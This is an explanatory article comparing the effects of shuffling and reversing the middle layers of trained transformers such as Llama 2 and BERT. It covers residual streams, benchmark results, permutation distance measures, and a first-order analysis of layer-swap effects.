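# Shuffling versus reversing the middle layers of a transformer

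## How a transformer's layers can be run out of order

A transformer is a neural network that processes its input through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the layers below it. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the design for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*, and it is now standard for large language models, which produce text by predicting it piece by piece. Training determines what each layer computes, with the layers in one fixed order. Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues (2026) point out in *Library of Layers (LoL)* that existing language models then use that order for every input.

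A researcher can take a trained transformer and, without changing its weights, run its layers in a different order, such as a random one (a shuffle) or the exact opposite of the trained one (a reversal). In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) tried both on the middle layers of Llama 2, a language model from Meta. The model's performance declined gradually in both cases, but shuffling hurt it less than reversal did. What passes from one layer to the next helps explain why the model might still work at all.

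### Tokens, updates and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and the layers then process these vectors. Transformers usually have 12 to 96 layers or more, according to *Transformers*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2025). The version of Llama 2 used in most of the reordering experiments has 32.

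Each layer (many papers call it a block) has two parts. The attention sublayer brings in information from other token positions, and the feed-forward sublayer then processes each position separately. All the layers of a model have this structure, but each has its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

A layer does not replace the vector that comes in. It computes something from the vector and adds the result on top. In the form that most current models use, the two steps are

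o = x + Attention(Norm(x))

h = o + FeedForward(Norm(o))

where x is the incoming vector, h is the outgoing one, and Norm rescales a vector so that its entries stay in a manageable range. (Attention also looks at the vectors of other tokens, so strictly x stands for all of them together.) Everything that layer number i adds in these two steps can go under one name, its update f_i(x), and the whole layer then comes down to a single rule:

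x → x + f_i(x)

The rule is older than the transformer. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) used it to build very deep image classifiers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named the running vector in a transformer the residual stream. After any layer, the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers so far have added. Each layer's addition stays in the stream for all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

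### Why any layer can follow any other

The update rule adds each layer's output to its input, so the two vectors must have the same length. Since the result is passed to the next layer, all the layers must use that same length. Vaswani and colleagues set it to 512 for every sublayer in the original transformer so that the additions would work and the layers could be stacked. As a side effect, the layers can run in any order without causing an error. Layer 5, for example, can take the output of layer 2 or layer 9 as its input instead of that of layer 4.

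Whether it computes anything useful is another matter. Matching lengths guarantee only that the numbers fit, and a plain network without the additions shows how little that can be worth. In a plain network each layer's output simply becomes the next layer's input, so three layers compute f_3(f_2(f_1(x))). Compare what layer 2 receives in the two designs:

- plain network: f_1(x)
- residual network: x + f_1(x)

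Without layer 1, layer 2 of the plain network receives x, which may look nothing like the f_1(x) it was trained on. Layer 2 of the residual network also receives x, but if the update was small, x is most of what it received before. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) tested this on image classifiers in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. They gave a plain 15-layer network the same width throughout so that they could remove any layer. Removing any single layer reduced its accuracy to chance. In a residual network with 54 blocks, removing a single block had a noticeable effect only if it was one of the few that shrink the image.

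This result came from removing layers from image networks, not reordering them, so it proves nothing about language models, but it does make the idea of reordering less strange. Sun and colleagues suspected that the additions push the middle layers during training towards a common way of representing information, which a plain network does not encourage. Their paper's title comes from a comparison of the layers to painters on an assembly line, each of whom adds a few strokes to a passing canvas. If the painters work in a different order, some of the background will cover the foreground, but the canvas will still show a picture.

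### The rearrangements

The experiments use a frozen model, meaning a trained model whose weights don't change after its layers are moved. If training continued, the layers could adapt to their new places, and a good score would be little evidence about the order they had learned. Sun and colleagues' tests of BERT, an older language model, are a partial exception, because BERT's standard evaluation includes a round of further training. They added a second evaluation with BERT's own weights frozen. Rahmani and colleagues instead built a model that learns during training to choose the order of its middle layers for each stretch of text, so an unusual order doesn't disrupt it.

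The experiments also mostly leave the two ends of the stack unchanged. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, found that removing the first layer, or swapping it with the second, was catastrophic in the models they tried, while such changes to layers between the two ends did little harm. "Middle layers" therefore means the layers left after excluding the sensitive first few and last few, though there is no agreed boundary. Sun and colleagues started from the centre of the stack and widened the affected group step by step, whereas Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, tried every unbroken stretch of layers.

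A toy stack of six layers can show the rearrangements. Layers 1 and 6 stay in place, and layers 2 to 5, the middle layers, are reordered.

| Rearrangement | Order of layers | What happens to the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Trained order | 1-2-3-4-5-6 | nothing |
| Shuffle | 1-4-2-5-3-6 (for example) | runs in an order drawn at random |
| Reversal | 1-5-4-3-2-6 | runs in exactly the opposite order |
| Swap | 1-3-2-4-5-6 (for example) | two neighbours trade places |
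| Skip | 1-6 | does not run |
| Parallel | 1-(2, 3, 4, 5 at once)-6 | every layer gets the output of layer 1 |

Shuffling and reversal make a clean comparison because both keep every layer and the same number of steps, and change only the order. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026), a study of models that make predictions from tables of data, relies on the same feature. A reversal is one particular order, while a shuffle is picked at random from many. Four layers have 24 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, so the result of a single shuffle depends partly on chance. Sun and colleagues averaged over ten random shuffles, and Calvo González and colleagues drew a new order every time the model ran.

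Skipping layers serves mainly as a baseline. If layers run out of order added only noise, the model would do better without them. Some studies skip all the middle layers, as in the table, and others skip one layer at a time.

Parallel execution comes in two versions that are easy to confuse. Write x for the output of layer 1 in the toy stack. Calvo González and colleagues add up the updates, so that layer 6 receives

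x + f_2(x) + f_3(x) + f_4(x) + f_5(x)

Sun and colleagues average the four layers' outputs instead, which gives

x + ¼ [f_2(x) + f_3(x) + f_4(x) + f_5(x)]

Averaging the updates from four layers gives a combined update that points the same way as their sum but is only a quarter as long. With twenty layers, it would be a twentieth as long. A poor result from averaging could therefore come from the smaller update as much as from the loss of order.

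### Reversal does not undo anything

Reversing the middle layers of a transformer changes the order in which they run, but each layer still computes an update and adds it, rather than subtracting it. In the order 1-5-4-3-2-6, layer 5 adds its update to the vector it receives from layer 1, and then layer 4 adds its own update to the result.

Undoing a layer is a separate and harder problem. It requires finding the input x for which x + f(x) equals a known output y, and in general no formula gives x. *Invertible Residual Networks* (2018) approximates x by starting with a guess, computing y − f(x), and repeating the calculation with the result as the next guess. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) explains that this is sure to work if f is a contraction, which means that f always brings two inputs closer together by at least some fixed proportion.

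For example, a layer that adds f(x) = x/2 to its input x turns 2 into 2 + 1 = 3. Running the layer again on 3 gives 4.5, which is further from the original 2. The undoing procedure, starting from 3, gives 1.5, then 2.25, then 1.875, and converges to 2. Ordinary training does nothing to make a layer's update a contraction, so the procedure is not guaranteed to work for a typical language model.

Reversing the middle layers changes their order, but each layer still performs its usual computation. It is understandable to confuse this with undoing the layers, since undoing a whole stack would also mean going from the last layer to the first.

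### Measuring the damage

Researchers mostly measure the harm from a rearrangement in one of two ways. The first is perplexity, which tracks how well the model predicts a text it has not trained on. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, define it for a text of N tokens as

perplexity = P(text)^(−1/N)

where P(text) is the probability the model gives to the whole text. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Their example is a language of three words: red, blue and green. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text, as if it faced three equally likely choices at every step. A model that gives red a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each scores 1.89 on the text "red red red red blue", because it is right most of the time.

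Calvo González and colleagues measured a perplexity of 6.2 for the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 with its layers in their trained order, and 9.1 with layers 15 to 25 shuffled. This means the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token fell from about 16% to about 11%. That is a real loss, but still far better than guessing among the thousands of tokens in the vocabulary. Perplexities are comparable only between models with identical vocabularies, and moving the layers doesn't change the vocabulary.

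A better perplexity does not guarantee better performance on a task, so many studies also report accuracy on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. For Llama 2, Sun and colleagues used science exam questions, commonsense problems and mathematical word problems, among others. Since guessing earns more on some tests than on others, they rescaled each one:

scaled score = (score − guessing) / (full model − guessing)

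Suppose guessing earns 25% on some test, the intact model gets 65% and the rearranged model gets 45%. The scaled score is then (45 − 25)/(65 − 25), or 0.5. The reported figure for Llama 2 is the median of these scores over the benchmarks, which can be high even if the model fails one test completely. The figure for BERT is a plain average without rescaling, so a drop of 0.1 does not mean the same amount of damage for both models.

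### What a difference between the two could mean

The order of Llama 2's middle layers matters, because shuffling and reversing them are not both harmless. But not every layer needs precisely the output of the layer that came before it in training, or both changes would be ruinous. These results are consistent with two compatible ideas. Neighbouring layers may constrain each other only weakly, so that a layer can do much of its work on a stream that its usual predecessor has not yet modified. The computation may also have an overall direction through the depth of the model, with some kinds of work belonging early and others late.

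The gap between shuffling and reversing bears on the second idea because both change nearly all of the layers' immediate predecessors. A reversal leaves no layer directly after the one it followed in training, and a random order preserves only about one such link on average, regardless of how many layers are shuffled. The example shuffle in the table, 1-4-2-5-3-6, preserves none. But it still runs layer 2 before layers 3 and 5, and layer 4 before layer 5, while the reversal leaves no two middle layers in their trained order.

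## What happened when middle layers were shuffled and reversed

Sun and colleagues wanted to know whether they could merge several layers of a trained transformer into one larger layer. That seems possible only if the layers work with information in the same form. To test this, they skipped the middle layers, repeated them, ran them in parallel and changed their order. They released the study as a preprint in 2024 and published it in 2025 at AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference.

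Owen He suggested comparing the layers to painters after seeing some of the early results. In the full version, each painter has a speciality, such as birds or wheels, and may pass the canvas on untouched. The painters share one vocabulary for paintings, so each can work on a canvas that comes from a different painter than usual. The authors call this a tool for thinking and not a rigorous theory, but it led to some of their tests, because a painter of wheels may have nothing to add until someone has painted a car.

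### The models and the growing window

Most of the experiments use the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, which has 32 layers of about 202 million weights each. The other main model is BERT-Large, which has 24 layers and 340 million weights. Llama 2 predicts each token from the tokens before it, while BERT processes a whole passage at once and is mostly used to classify text. Smaller experiments use Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, which are about the same size as Llama 2 and predict text the same way.

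Sun and colleagues compared the residual stream at different depths to see where the middle layers begin and end. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In Llama 2, the streams in the middle all resembled each other, and even the output of the fourth layer from the bottom was close to that of the fourth from the top. The streams at the first two and last two layers differed from those in the middle. Some similarity is inevitable because each layer only adds to the vector it receives, and the authors caution that high similarity only *may* indicate a shared form of representation. They put more weight on a performance test that showed the same boundaries, in which skipping a single layer near the start was catastrophic but skipping one in the middle was not.

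The researchers then rearranged a window of layers around the centre of the stack. In Llama 2 the centre is layer 16, and the window grows by one layer on each side, from 1 layer to 3, then 5, and eventually 31. A window of five covers layers 14 to 18, and the layers outside it run as usual. Based on the similarity measurements, windows of up to 27 layers contain only middle layers. Wider windows include at least one of the unusual layers near the ends, so a poor score at those widths is weaker evidence about the middle layers.

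The Llama 2 results come from five benchmarks. ARC consists of science exam questions, HellaSwag tests common sense, and WinoGrande requires choosing which of two things a sentence refers to. GSM8K consists of mathematical word problems, and LAMBADA tests the prediction of a word from a long passage. The reported figure is the median of the five scores, on the scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is the intact model. The shuffling figure is also averaged over ten random orders. Reversal needs no such average because each window of layers can be reversed in only one way.

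### A gradual decline, steeper for reversal

Llama 2 and BERT both got gradually worse as the window widened, whether the layers in it were shuffled or reversed. Sun and colleagues call this "graceful degradation", and they answer "somewhat" to their own question of whether layer order matters. "Graceful" here means that performance declines step by step instead of collapsing suddenly, not that the losses are small at every width. In *Exploring the Functional Roles of Transformer Layers*, a plainer summary written for their company, coauthors Nain and Pickett (2024) call both changes less harmful than initially expected.

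Shuffling the middle layers did less damage than reversing them. The paper plots the two results as curves but doesn't give a number for the gap between them. The experiment's design limits how large that gap can be when the window of rearranged layers is narrow. In a window of one layer nothing moves, so the gap is zero. A window of three has only six possible orders, including the trained order and its reverse, so on average a third of the shuffles either change nothing or match the reversal. A window of five has 120 possible orders, so these two come up too rarely to matter much.

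The gap between shuffling and reversing must also shrink at wide widths, where both curves approach zero, because a model that is already guessing can't do much worse. The gap can therefore be large only at intermediate widths, where a random order can differ greatly from the reversal and the model still works well enough for the difference to show.

Both reorderings also did better than skipping the same layers. So even in reverse order, the middle layers improve the stream on balance, although each receives an input it never had in training. This is a stronger result than the gradual decline alone, because that decline could also occur if the model could manage without a few of its layers.

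Sun and colleagues briefly explain the gap between shuffling and reversal. They argue that a reversal is the exact opposite of the trained order, so any random order must be at least as consistent with training. By consistency they mean that a layer that came later in training still comes later. Almost any shuffle keeps some pairs of layers in their trained order, while a reversal keeps none.

This correctly describes the orders, and one can count the pairs exactly, but it doesn't fully explain the damage. It doesn't tell us why a layer should benefit from having certain other layers somewhere before it, when the layer directly before it is probably the wrong one anyway. The authors present it as one possible explanation and don't develop it. They also leave to future work the broader question of why transformers tolerate rearrangement at all. They suggest trying the same rearrangements on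 a transformer trained without residual additions. Such a model performs poorly to begin with, but if the additions are what makes the layers compatible, reordering should wipe out whatever it had learned.

### How the other rearrangements compare

The team plotted six rearrangements together. The table lists them from least to most harmful, using a window of five layers as the example.

| Rearrangement | What happens to layers 14 to 18 |
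|---|---|
| Looped parallel | All five run on the same input, and the average of their outputs goes through the group again, for three rounds in total |
| Shuffle | Each runs once, in a random order |
| Reversal | Each runs once, in the opposite order |
| Parallel | All five run on the same input, and the average of their outputs goes to layer 19 |
| Skip | None of them runs |
| Repeated centre | Layer 16 runs five times, and the other four do not run |

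(With a window of one layer the ranking is different. Looped parallel then runs a single layer three times, while shuffling, reversal and the plain parallel version leave the model intact.)

Replacing the middle layers with copies of the centre layer hurt performance by far the most, and accuracy soon fell to chance. This rules out the simplest explanation for why order might matter so little, which is that all the middle layers do the same thing. If they did, five copies of layer 16 should work about as well as layers 14 to 18.

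Repeating the centre layer adds as many updates to the stream as reversing the middle layers does, but it scores below skipping them, while reversal scores above skipping. Reversal must therefore beat skipping partly because of what the layers add, not only because later layers receive the usual number of updates.

To find out why repetition was so harmful, Sun and colleagues looked at the residual stream with a window of five. After skipping, the similarities between layers followed the same pattern as in the intact model. After repetition, the streams drifted apart. They compare this to a painter who keeps adding wheels to the same canvas until it looks unlike anything the next painter has learned to work on.

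### Does the wrong order beat no order?

Running the middle layers in parallel worked less well than reversing them, which Sun and colleagues call curious. The parallel version averages the layers' outputs, so the wider the window, the smaller the combined update and the more the result resembles skipping the layers. The worse result could come from this averaging, from the loss of order, or from both, so it doesn't show that reverse order is better than no order.

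The looped version gives a hint about how much size matters. Suppose the updates stay roughly the same from one round to the next. After k rounds with a window of M layers, the stream is then approximately

x + (k/M) [f_1(x) + f_2(x) + … + f_M(x)]

where the layers in the window are numbered from 1 to M. With k = M the model adds the full sum. If the size of the update were the main problem, wider windows should therefore need more rounds. They do: the team tried up to 28 rounds and found that the best number was roughly proportional to the number of layers. The exceptions were windows of 29 and 31 layers, which are also the ones that reach beyond the middle.

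However, the size of the updates can't fully explain the results. Three rounds restore only three fifths of the full length in a window of five, and a seventh in a window of 21. Yet the version with three rounds was the best of all six overall, ahead of shuffling, which adds updates of the usual size. The paper gives a different reason for trying it, which is that some layers may contribute only when they get a suitable input, like the painter who adds wheels once there is a car. When layers run in parallel, such a layer has no access to what the others are adding until the next round. Both explanations predict that looping will help, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

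Calvo González and colleagues come closer to a clean test, because they add up the parallel updates without averaging them. When they ran layers 17 to 27 of Llama 2 7B in parallel, its perplexity rose to 9.3, close to the 9.1 they got by shuffling layers 15 to 25. They report that the two methods gave similar results over the windows they tried. With full-size updates, then, removing the order of the layers raises perplexity about as much as randomizing it.

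They did not test reversal, and perplexity is a different measure from a median of benchmark scores, so we can't tell from these two studies whether reversal would also beat the summed version. If the summed version did about as well as shuffling, and shuffling did better than reversal, as the two studies suggest, then running the layers in parallel would beat running them in reverse, the opposite of the result with averaging. This is a guess from two separate experiments, but it is enough to show that reversal doing better than averaged parallel execution is not evidence in favour of running layers backwards.

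### Which tasks suffer most

Under most of the rearrangements, including reversal, Llama 2's scores fell most on GSM8K and ARC and less on HellaSwag and WinoGrande. When the layers ran in parallel, performance declined gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K. Sun and colleagues conclude that layer order matters more for mathematics and reasoning than for tasks that need only a general grasp of meaning.

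In one example, a word problem asks for the total cost of three sets of clothes, with shorts at $16.50, pants at $22.50 and shoes at $42. The intact model multiplies each price by three, gets $49.50, $67.50 and $126, and adds them to reach the correct total of $243. With a window of only three layers running in parallel, the model still sets up the right multiplications but gets the arithmetic wrong. Its results are $50.50, $70.50 and $142, and it gives their sum as $192.50 instead of $263. This is a single answer from a model with parallel layers, and a model with reordered layers might fail differently.

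The evidence that ARC and GSM8K are sensitive specifically to the order of the layers is weaker than the paper's "Yes!" suggests. Skipping layers also hurt these two benchmarks the most, even though it leaves the remaining layers in their trained order, so they may simply be more fragile under any disturbance. GSM8K is also fragile because the rearranged model has to write out a solution token by token, and one mistake along the way can ruin the final answer. That can't explain the steep decline on ARC, where the model only has to choose among given answers. Something about harder questions does seem to make them sensitive to changes in the layers.

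The main curves for Llama 2 show the median of five task scores, so if ARC and GSM8K are the two lowest, the median stays the same however far they fall. The curves appear to decline gently mostly because of the tasks that tolerate rearrangement best. An average over all five would also reflect the drops in ARC and GSM8K.

### BERT and the problem of further training

Sun and colleagues tested BERT on seven benchmarks from GLUE, a collection of language tests, including tests of grammar, paraphrase, sentiment and whether one sentence follows from another. They left out two others because of the computation they required. Shuffling and looped parallel execution again did the least damage, even though BERT differs from Llama 2 in its size, its training and the way it processes text.

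The standard GLUE procedure includes a round of further training, so its curves mix the initial harm from changing the layers with an unknown amount of recovery or further harm. In a side experiment with Llama 2, the team skipped some of the model's layers and then trained the rest for one pass through the ARC training questions. Training reduced the damage when the model had lost fewer than 30% of its layers and increased it when the model had lost more.

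In the second evaluation, BERT's own weights stayed frozen and training changed only the head, a small component on top that turns BERT's output into an answer. In both evaluations, looped parallel execution sometimes scored higher than the intact model. This may be chance or an effect of the extra computation in the additional rounds, but it is a reason not to read much into small differences between BERT's scores. Even with BERT's weights frozen, the head can learn to adapt to a disturbed stream. Llama 2 had no such training in the reordering experiments, so its results are the cleaner evidence that reversal does more damage than shuffling.

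### Other language models

Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama 2. Since Mistral has different weights, this suggests the result wasn't an accident of one training run, but the two designs are so similar that it provides little evidence about transformers in general. Pythia 6.9B, the more informative case, was less robust than the other two, especially when the order of its layers changed.

Sun and colleagues report that Llama 2 and Pythia differ in how well they tolerate reordering, even at nearly the same size, but they don't look for the cause. Similarity measurements show a clear beginning, middle and end even in a version of Pythia with only 70 million weights, so the cause isn't that Pythia lacks a distinct middle section. A difference in design might play a part. Within each layer of Llama 2, the feed-forward sublayer works on the stream after attention has updated it, while in Pythia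 the two sublayers run side by side on the same input. However, Pythia also had different training data, and no experiment separates these possibilities.

The team tested the larger 40-layer and 80-layer versions of Llama 2 only by skipping layers. When the models lost the same proportion of their layers, their performance declined similarly. Reordering would plausibly also have similar effects across sizes, but skipping layers does not test this.

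Research on newer language models has shifted somewhat, towards rearrangements that might improve a model. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) describes experiments with the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B. Running layers 18 to 22 and then immediately running them again raised the model's accuracy on questions from six subjects in MMLU-Pro, a demanding exam-style benchmark, without further training.

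This change has little in common with replacing the neighbours of Llama 2's centre layer with copies of it, which had a seemingly opposite effect. In Qwen3-8B all five layers still run in their trained order before they run again, whereas in Llama 2 four of the five were missing. A closer comparison is another test by Sun and colleagues, who ran layers of Llama 2 two and three times and never scored above the intact model. The two models may respond differently to repetition, or the choice of layers may be decisive, since layers 18 to 22 were the best block to repeat among those tried in Qwen3-8B. The choice certainly matters near the bottom of the stack, where repeating or skipping a block that included layers on both sides of layer 6 made the model's accuracy collapse. This suggests that newer models also have a boundary between their early and middle layers.

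None of this compares shuffling with reversal. The evidence for that comparison in language models still comes mainly from the experiments on Llama 2 and BERT, with shorter checks on Mistral and Pythia. There appears to be no direct repeat on a language model from 2025 or 2026. *When Does Depth Help?* tested changes of layer order in 2026 on a model that makes predictions from tables of data, and found that they reduced its performance on average.

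## How far a shuffle and a reversal are from the trained order

Sun and colleagues explain the gap between shuffling and reversal by how much of the trained order each one preserves. Whether this explanation works depends on how one measures order. Reversal changes the relative order of every pair of middle layers, which no other rearrangement does, but it keeps neighbouring middle layers next to each other.

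Cicirello (2022), in *On Fitness Landscape Analysis of Permutation Problems*, surveys 14 ways to measure the distance between two orders of the same items. Three of them are enough here: inversions, displacement and neighbours. The running example is a window of 16 middle layers, numbered 1 to 16, which is half of Llama 2's stack. (The windows in the Llama 2 experiments had an odd number of layers, so the nearest real cases are 15 and 17.)

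### Pairs that change order

An inversion is a pair of layers whose relative order differs from the trained order. In the toy stack, the shuffle 1-4-2-5-3-6 runs layer 4 before layers 2 and 3, and layer 5 before layer 3. That makes three inversions among the six pairs of middle layers, while reversal would invert all six. Cicirello also describes the number of inversions as the smallest number of swaps between adjacent items that turns one order into the other.

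Sixteen layers form 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs, and reversal inverts all of them. A random order has 60 inversions on average, because any order and its reverse have 120 between them, with each pair inverted in exactly one of the two.

Individual shuffles vary around that average. One can build a random order by inserting the layers one at a time. The k-th layer can go into any of k places, and depending on the place it creates anywhere from 0 to k − 1 new inversions, all equally likely. Adding up the variances of these independent steps gives, for n layers,

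variance = n(n − 1)(2n + 5) / 72

*Poisson approximation for large permutation groups* (2024) gives the same formula and adds that the distribution of the number of inversions approaches a bell curve as n grows. For 16 layers, the variance is 123.3 and the standard deviation is about 11.1, so reversal lies 60/11.1, or 5.4, standard deviations above the average. Reversal is the only one of about 21 trillion possible orders with 120 inversions. The most disordered of ten random shuffles will typically have about 77. The gap is smaller with fewer layers, and with five, reversal is only 2.4 standard deviations above the average.

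Kendall tau puts the number of inversions, I, on a scale that doesn't depend on the number of layers:

tau = 1 − 4I / (n(n − 1))

The trained order scores 1 and its reverse scores −1. A random shuffle scores 0 on average, halfway between the two, and about 95% of shuffles of 16 layers score between −0.37 and 0.37.

### How far the layers move

Displacement is the number of positions a layer has moved. Reversal moves the two outermost of the 16 layers by 15 positions each, the next two by 13, and so on down to the two in the centre, which move by 1. The total displacement is 128, the maximum for any order of 16 layers.

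Diaconis and Graham worked out the mean and variance of the total displacement for a random order, and *Concentration inequalities with exchangeable pairs*, a doctoral thesis, restates their result. The mean is (n² − 1)/3 and the variance is (n + 1)(2n² + 7)/45. For 16 layers, the mean is 85 and the standard deviation is 14, so reversal, at the maximum of 128, is about three standard deviations above the mean. Any order that moves every layer to the opposite half of the window also reaches 128.

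The totals don't show how far each layer moves. A shuffle moves the first and last of the middle layers by 7.5 positions each on average, and the two central ones by 4. Reversal moves the first and last by 15 positions and the central two by 1. If the harm came mostly from moving the central layers, reversal should do less harm than a shuffle.

Total displacement is always between one and two times the number of inversions. *A Weighted Generalization of the Graham-Diaconis Inequality for Ranked List Similarity* (2018) illustrates this bound by going through every order of ten items. The average order had half the maximum number of inversions and about two thirds of the maximum displacement, and the same fractions hold for 16 layers. By both measures, reversal is further from the trained order than a typical shuffle, but how much further depends on the measure. A typical shuffle would do half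 as much damage as a reversal if damage were proportional to inversions, and about two thirds as much if it were proportional to displacement.

### Neighbours that stay together

Sixteen layers form 15 pairs of neighbours, in which one layer ran directly after the other in training. Reversal keeps all 15 pairs adjacent but swaps the order within each, so layer 9 runs directly after layer 10 instead of before it.

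A random order separates nearly all pairs of neighbouring layers. With n layers, each pair has a 2/n chance of staying adjacent, so the expected number that do is 2(n − 1)/n, or about 1.9 for 16 layers. Homberger (2012), in *Counting Fixed-Length Permutation Patterns*, proves this formula and an exact one for the variance, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.3 for 16 layers. As the number of layers grows, the chance that a shuffle preserves no pairs approaches 1/e², or roughly 14%. Only the trained order and its exact reverse preserve every pair.

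| Measure, for 16 layers | Trained order | Random order, on average | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversions | 0 | 60 | 120 |
| Kendall tau | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Total displacement | 0 | 85 | 128 |
| Neighbours still side by side | 15 | 1.9 | 15 |

In Llama 2, reversing the middle layers did more damage than shuffling them. If a middle layer depended mainly on being close to its old neighbours, reversal should have been nearly harmless and shuffling much worse, so that closeness can't be what protects a shuffled model.

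Cicirello contrasts the travelling salesperson problem, where the aim is to find the shortest tour of a set of cities, with many scheduling problems. The length of a tour depends only on which cities are next to each other, so reversing the route doesn't change it. In these scheduling problems, a long job can delay another from anywhere earlier in the schedule. The order of Llama 2's middle layers evidently matters beyond which layers are next to each other.

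Links that a reversal flips arguably shouldn't count as preserved. In training, layer 10 received the output of layer 9, and after reversal it receives the output of layer 11. Counting only links in the original direction correctly ranks a shuffle as closer to the trained order than a reversal. But a typical shuffle keeps only about one of the 15 links, and more than a third of shuffles keep none. It would be surprising if so small a difference produced the gap between shuffling and reversal.

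The relative order of the layers is a better candidate, because the two rearrangements change it by very different amounts. In the trained order, layer 16 works on a stream that already contains the updates of the other 15 layers in the window. On average, half of those layers still run before it after a shuffle, but none do after a reversal.

### Does damage grow with inversions?

This is the idea behind Sun and colleagues' remark that any random order is at least as consistent with training as a reversal. The remark is true by definition, but it explains the gap only if damage grows with the number of inversions, and whether it does depends on the model. It doesn't in every model, since *When Does Depth Help?* found a model for tabular data that was more accurate after reversal than after shuffling.

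The Llama 2 results are a weak test of the claim. They give only three points at each width: no inversions for the intact model, about half the maximum for the shuffles, and the maximum for reversal. Averaging over ten shuffles makes the middle point steadier but hides whether the more disordered shuffles did worse. Even individual scores would not rule out displacement as the explanation. Across all 3.6 million orders of ten items, Cicirello found a correlation of 0.93 between inversions and total displacement, and of zero between inversions and separated neighbours. Ordinary shuffles can therefore distinguish the effect of separating neighbours from the effects of the other two measures, but they can hardly distinguish inversions from displacement, which would take orders built for the purpose.

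Comparing windows of different widths would help a little in telling whether inversions or total displacement better explains the damage. Reversing 15 layers creates 105 inversions, as does shuffling 21 layers, on average. If inversions alone determined the damage, the two should hurt Llama 2 about equally. If total displacement determined it, reversing 15 layers should match shuffling about 18. Sun and colleagues tested windows of 15, 17, 19 and 21 layers but didn't make this comparison. It would be only approximate, because a wider window includes layers closer to the sensitive ends.

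### An early test on an image network

In 2016, Veit and colleagues found more direct evidence that damage rises with inversions. They took a trained image classifier, a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks, swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks, and measured the error without further training. The error rose smoothly as they made more swaps and Kendall tau fell. They found this surprising because it suggests that a residual network can be rearranged to some extent after training.

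Their plot covers only a small part of the scale, however, from a tau of 1 down to 0.84, where 8% of the pairs are inversions. More swaps would not have brought tau to −1, because random swaps gradually turn any order into a random one, and the average tau of a random order is 0. In this network, tau probably could not have fallen even to 0. The team swapped only blocks of compatible dimensions, and the standard 110-layer design has three stages of 18 blocks, each stage working at a lower resolution than the one before. A block can't leave its stage, so two blocks from different stages always keep their order. If the score covers all 54 blocks, shuffling every stage completely would still leave tau at about 0.7.

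A fair comparison with Llama 2 must count pairs in the same way, over all 32 layers (496 pairs) rather than only within the window, where reversal scores −1. Reversing the middle 16 layers then gives a tau of 0.52, and shuffling them gives 0.76 on average. Both are more disordered than anything the image network's curve covers. Narrower windows fall within its range. Reversing nine layers of Llama 2, for example, gives 0.85. The smooth rise in error therefore covers only amounts of disorder like those in the mildest Llama 2 experiments. Applying it to wider windows means extrapolating from small disturbances to large ones, as well as from image classifiers to language models.

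Starting from the trained order, each swap moves two blocks, separates up to four pairs of neighbours and adds at least one inversion. Because all three measures get worse together, the error would probably have risen just as smoothly if the team had plotted it against any of them. The experiment is good evidence that more disorder does more damage, but it doesn't show that inversions in particular are responsible.

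### Counting paths

Veit and colleagues interpreted their result in terms of paths, which suggests one reason inversions might matter. Because every block adds its output to its input, the network can be seen as a collection of paths, each passing through some blocks and bypassing the rest. A network with n blocks has 2ⁿ paths, or 65,536 for 16 blocks. Reordering the blocks removes some of these paths and creates others that never existed in training.

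A path through two blocks survives if and only if those blocks stay in the same order. A random shuffle of 16 blocks therefore preserves, on average, 60 of the 120 two-block paths, while reversal preserves none. Reversal leaves only 17 paths, which are the 16 through a single block and the one that bypasses every block. Counting paths of every length, a random order preserves about 296 on average. Both totals are less than half a percent of the original paths. If the model depended equally on all its paths, shuffling would therefore do nearly as much damage as reversal, and either would remove most of the model's performance. For the model to keep more of its performance than that, the most important paths would have to be short, or the new paths would have to perform some of the same functions as the lost ones.

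One peer reviewer of Veit and colleagues' paper pointed out that splitting the network into separate paths is exact only if the blocks are linear, which they are not. Another thought the reordering experiment gave too little support for the paper's main thesis, that a residual network behaves like an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined.

A third reviewer proposed a simpler explanation, that the network still worked after losing a block because each block's output is small compared with the sum of all the blocks' outputs. The reviewer had confirmed this in experiments on deep residual networks. The same reasoning would explain why a few swaps do little harm, since they change each block's input by only a few small updates. It is less clear that this is enough to explain the effect of reversing 16 layers, where the last layer's input loses 15 updates and the first layer's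 input gains 15 that it never included in training.

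## Why changing the order changes the output

Moving a layer changes its input, which usually changes the update it computes. Sun and colleagues measured the effect on the output but didn't develop a theory of it. For small updates, a short calculation gives the change in the output and can be used to predict how much worse reversal should be than shuffling. Several papers contain parts of this calculation, but using it to compare reversal with shuffling is an inference. Trained language models also may not meet the calculation's main assumption.

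### Two layers

Suppose layer i runs first and layer j second. Layer j computes its update from a stream that already contains layer i's:

x + f_i(x) + f_j(x + f_i(x))

If layer i had not run, layer j would have added f_j(x). Layer i's effect on layer j is therefore f_j(x + f_i(x)) − f_j(x). When f_i(x) is small, this is close to J_j f_i, where J_j is the derivative of layer j's update at x. (The stream is a long list of numbers, so the derivative is a matrix, called the Jacobian. It converts a small change in the input into the resulting change in the update.) With everything evaluated at x, the two orders give approximately

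i first: x + f_i + f_j + J_j f_i

j first: x + f_i + f_j + J_i f_j

Only the last terms differ. If the trained order was i then j, swapping the layers changes the output by

J_i f_j − J_j f_i

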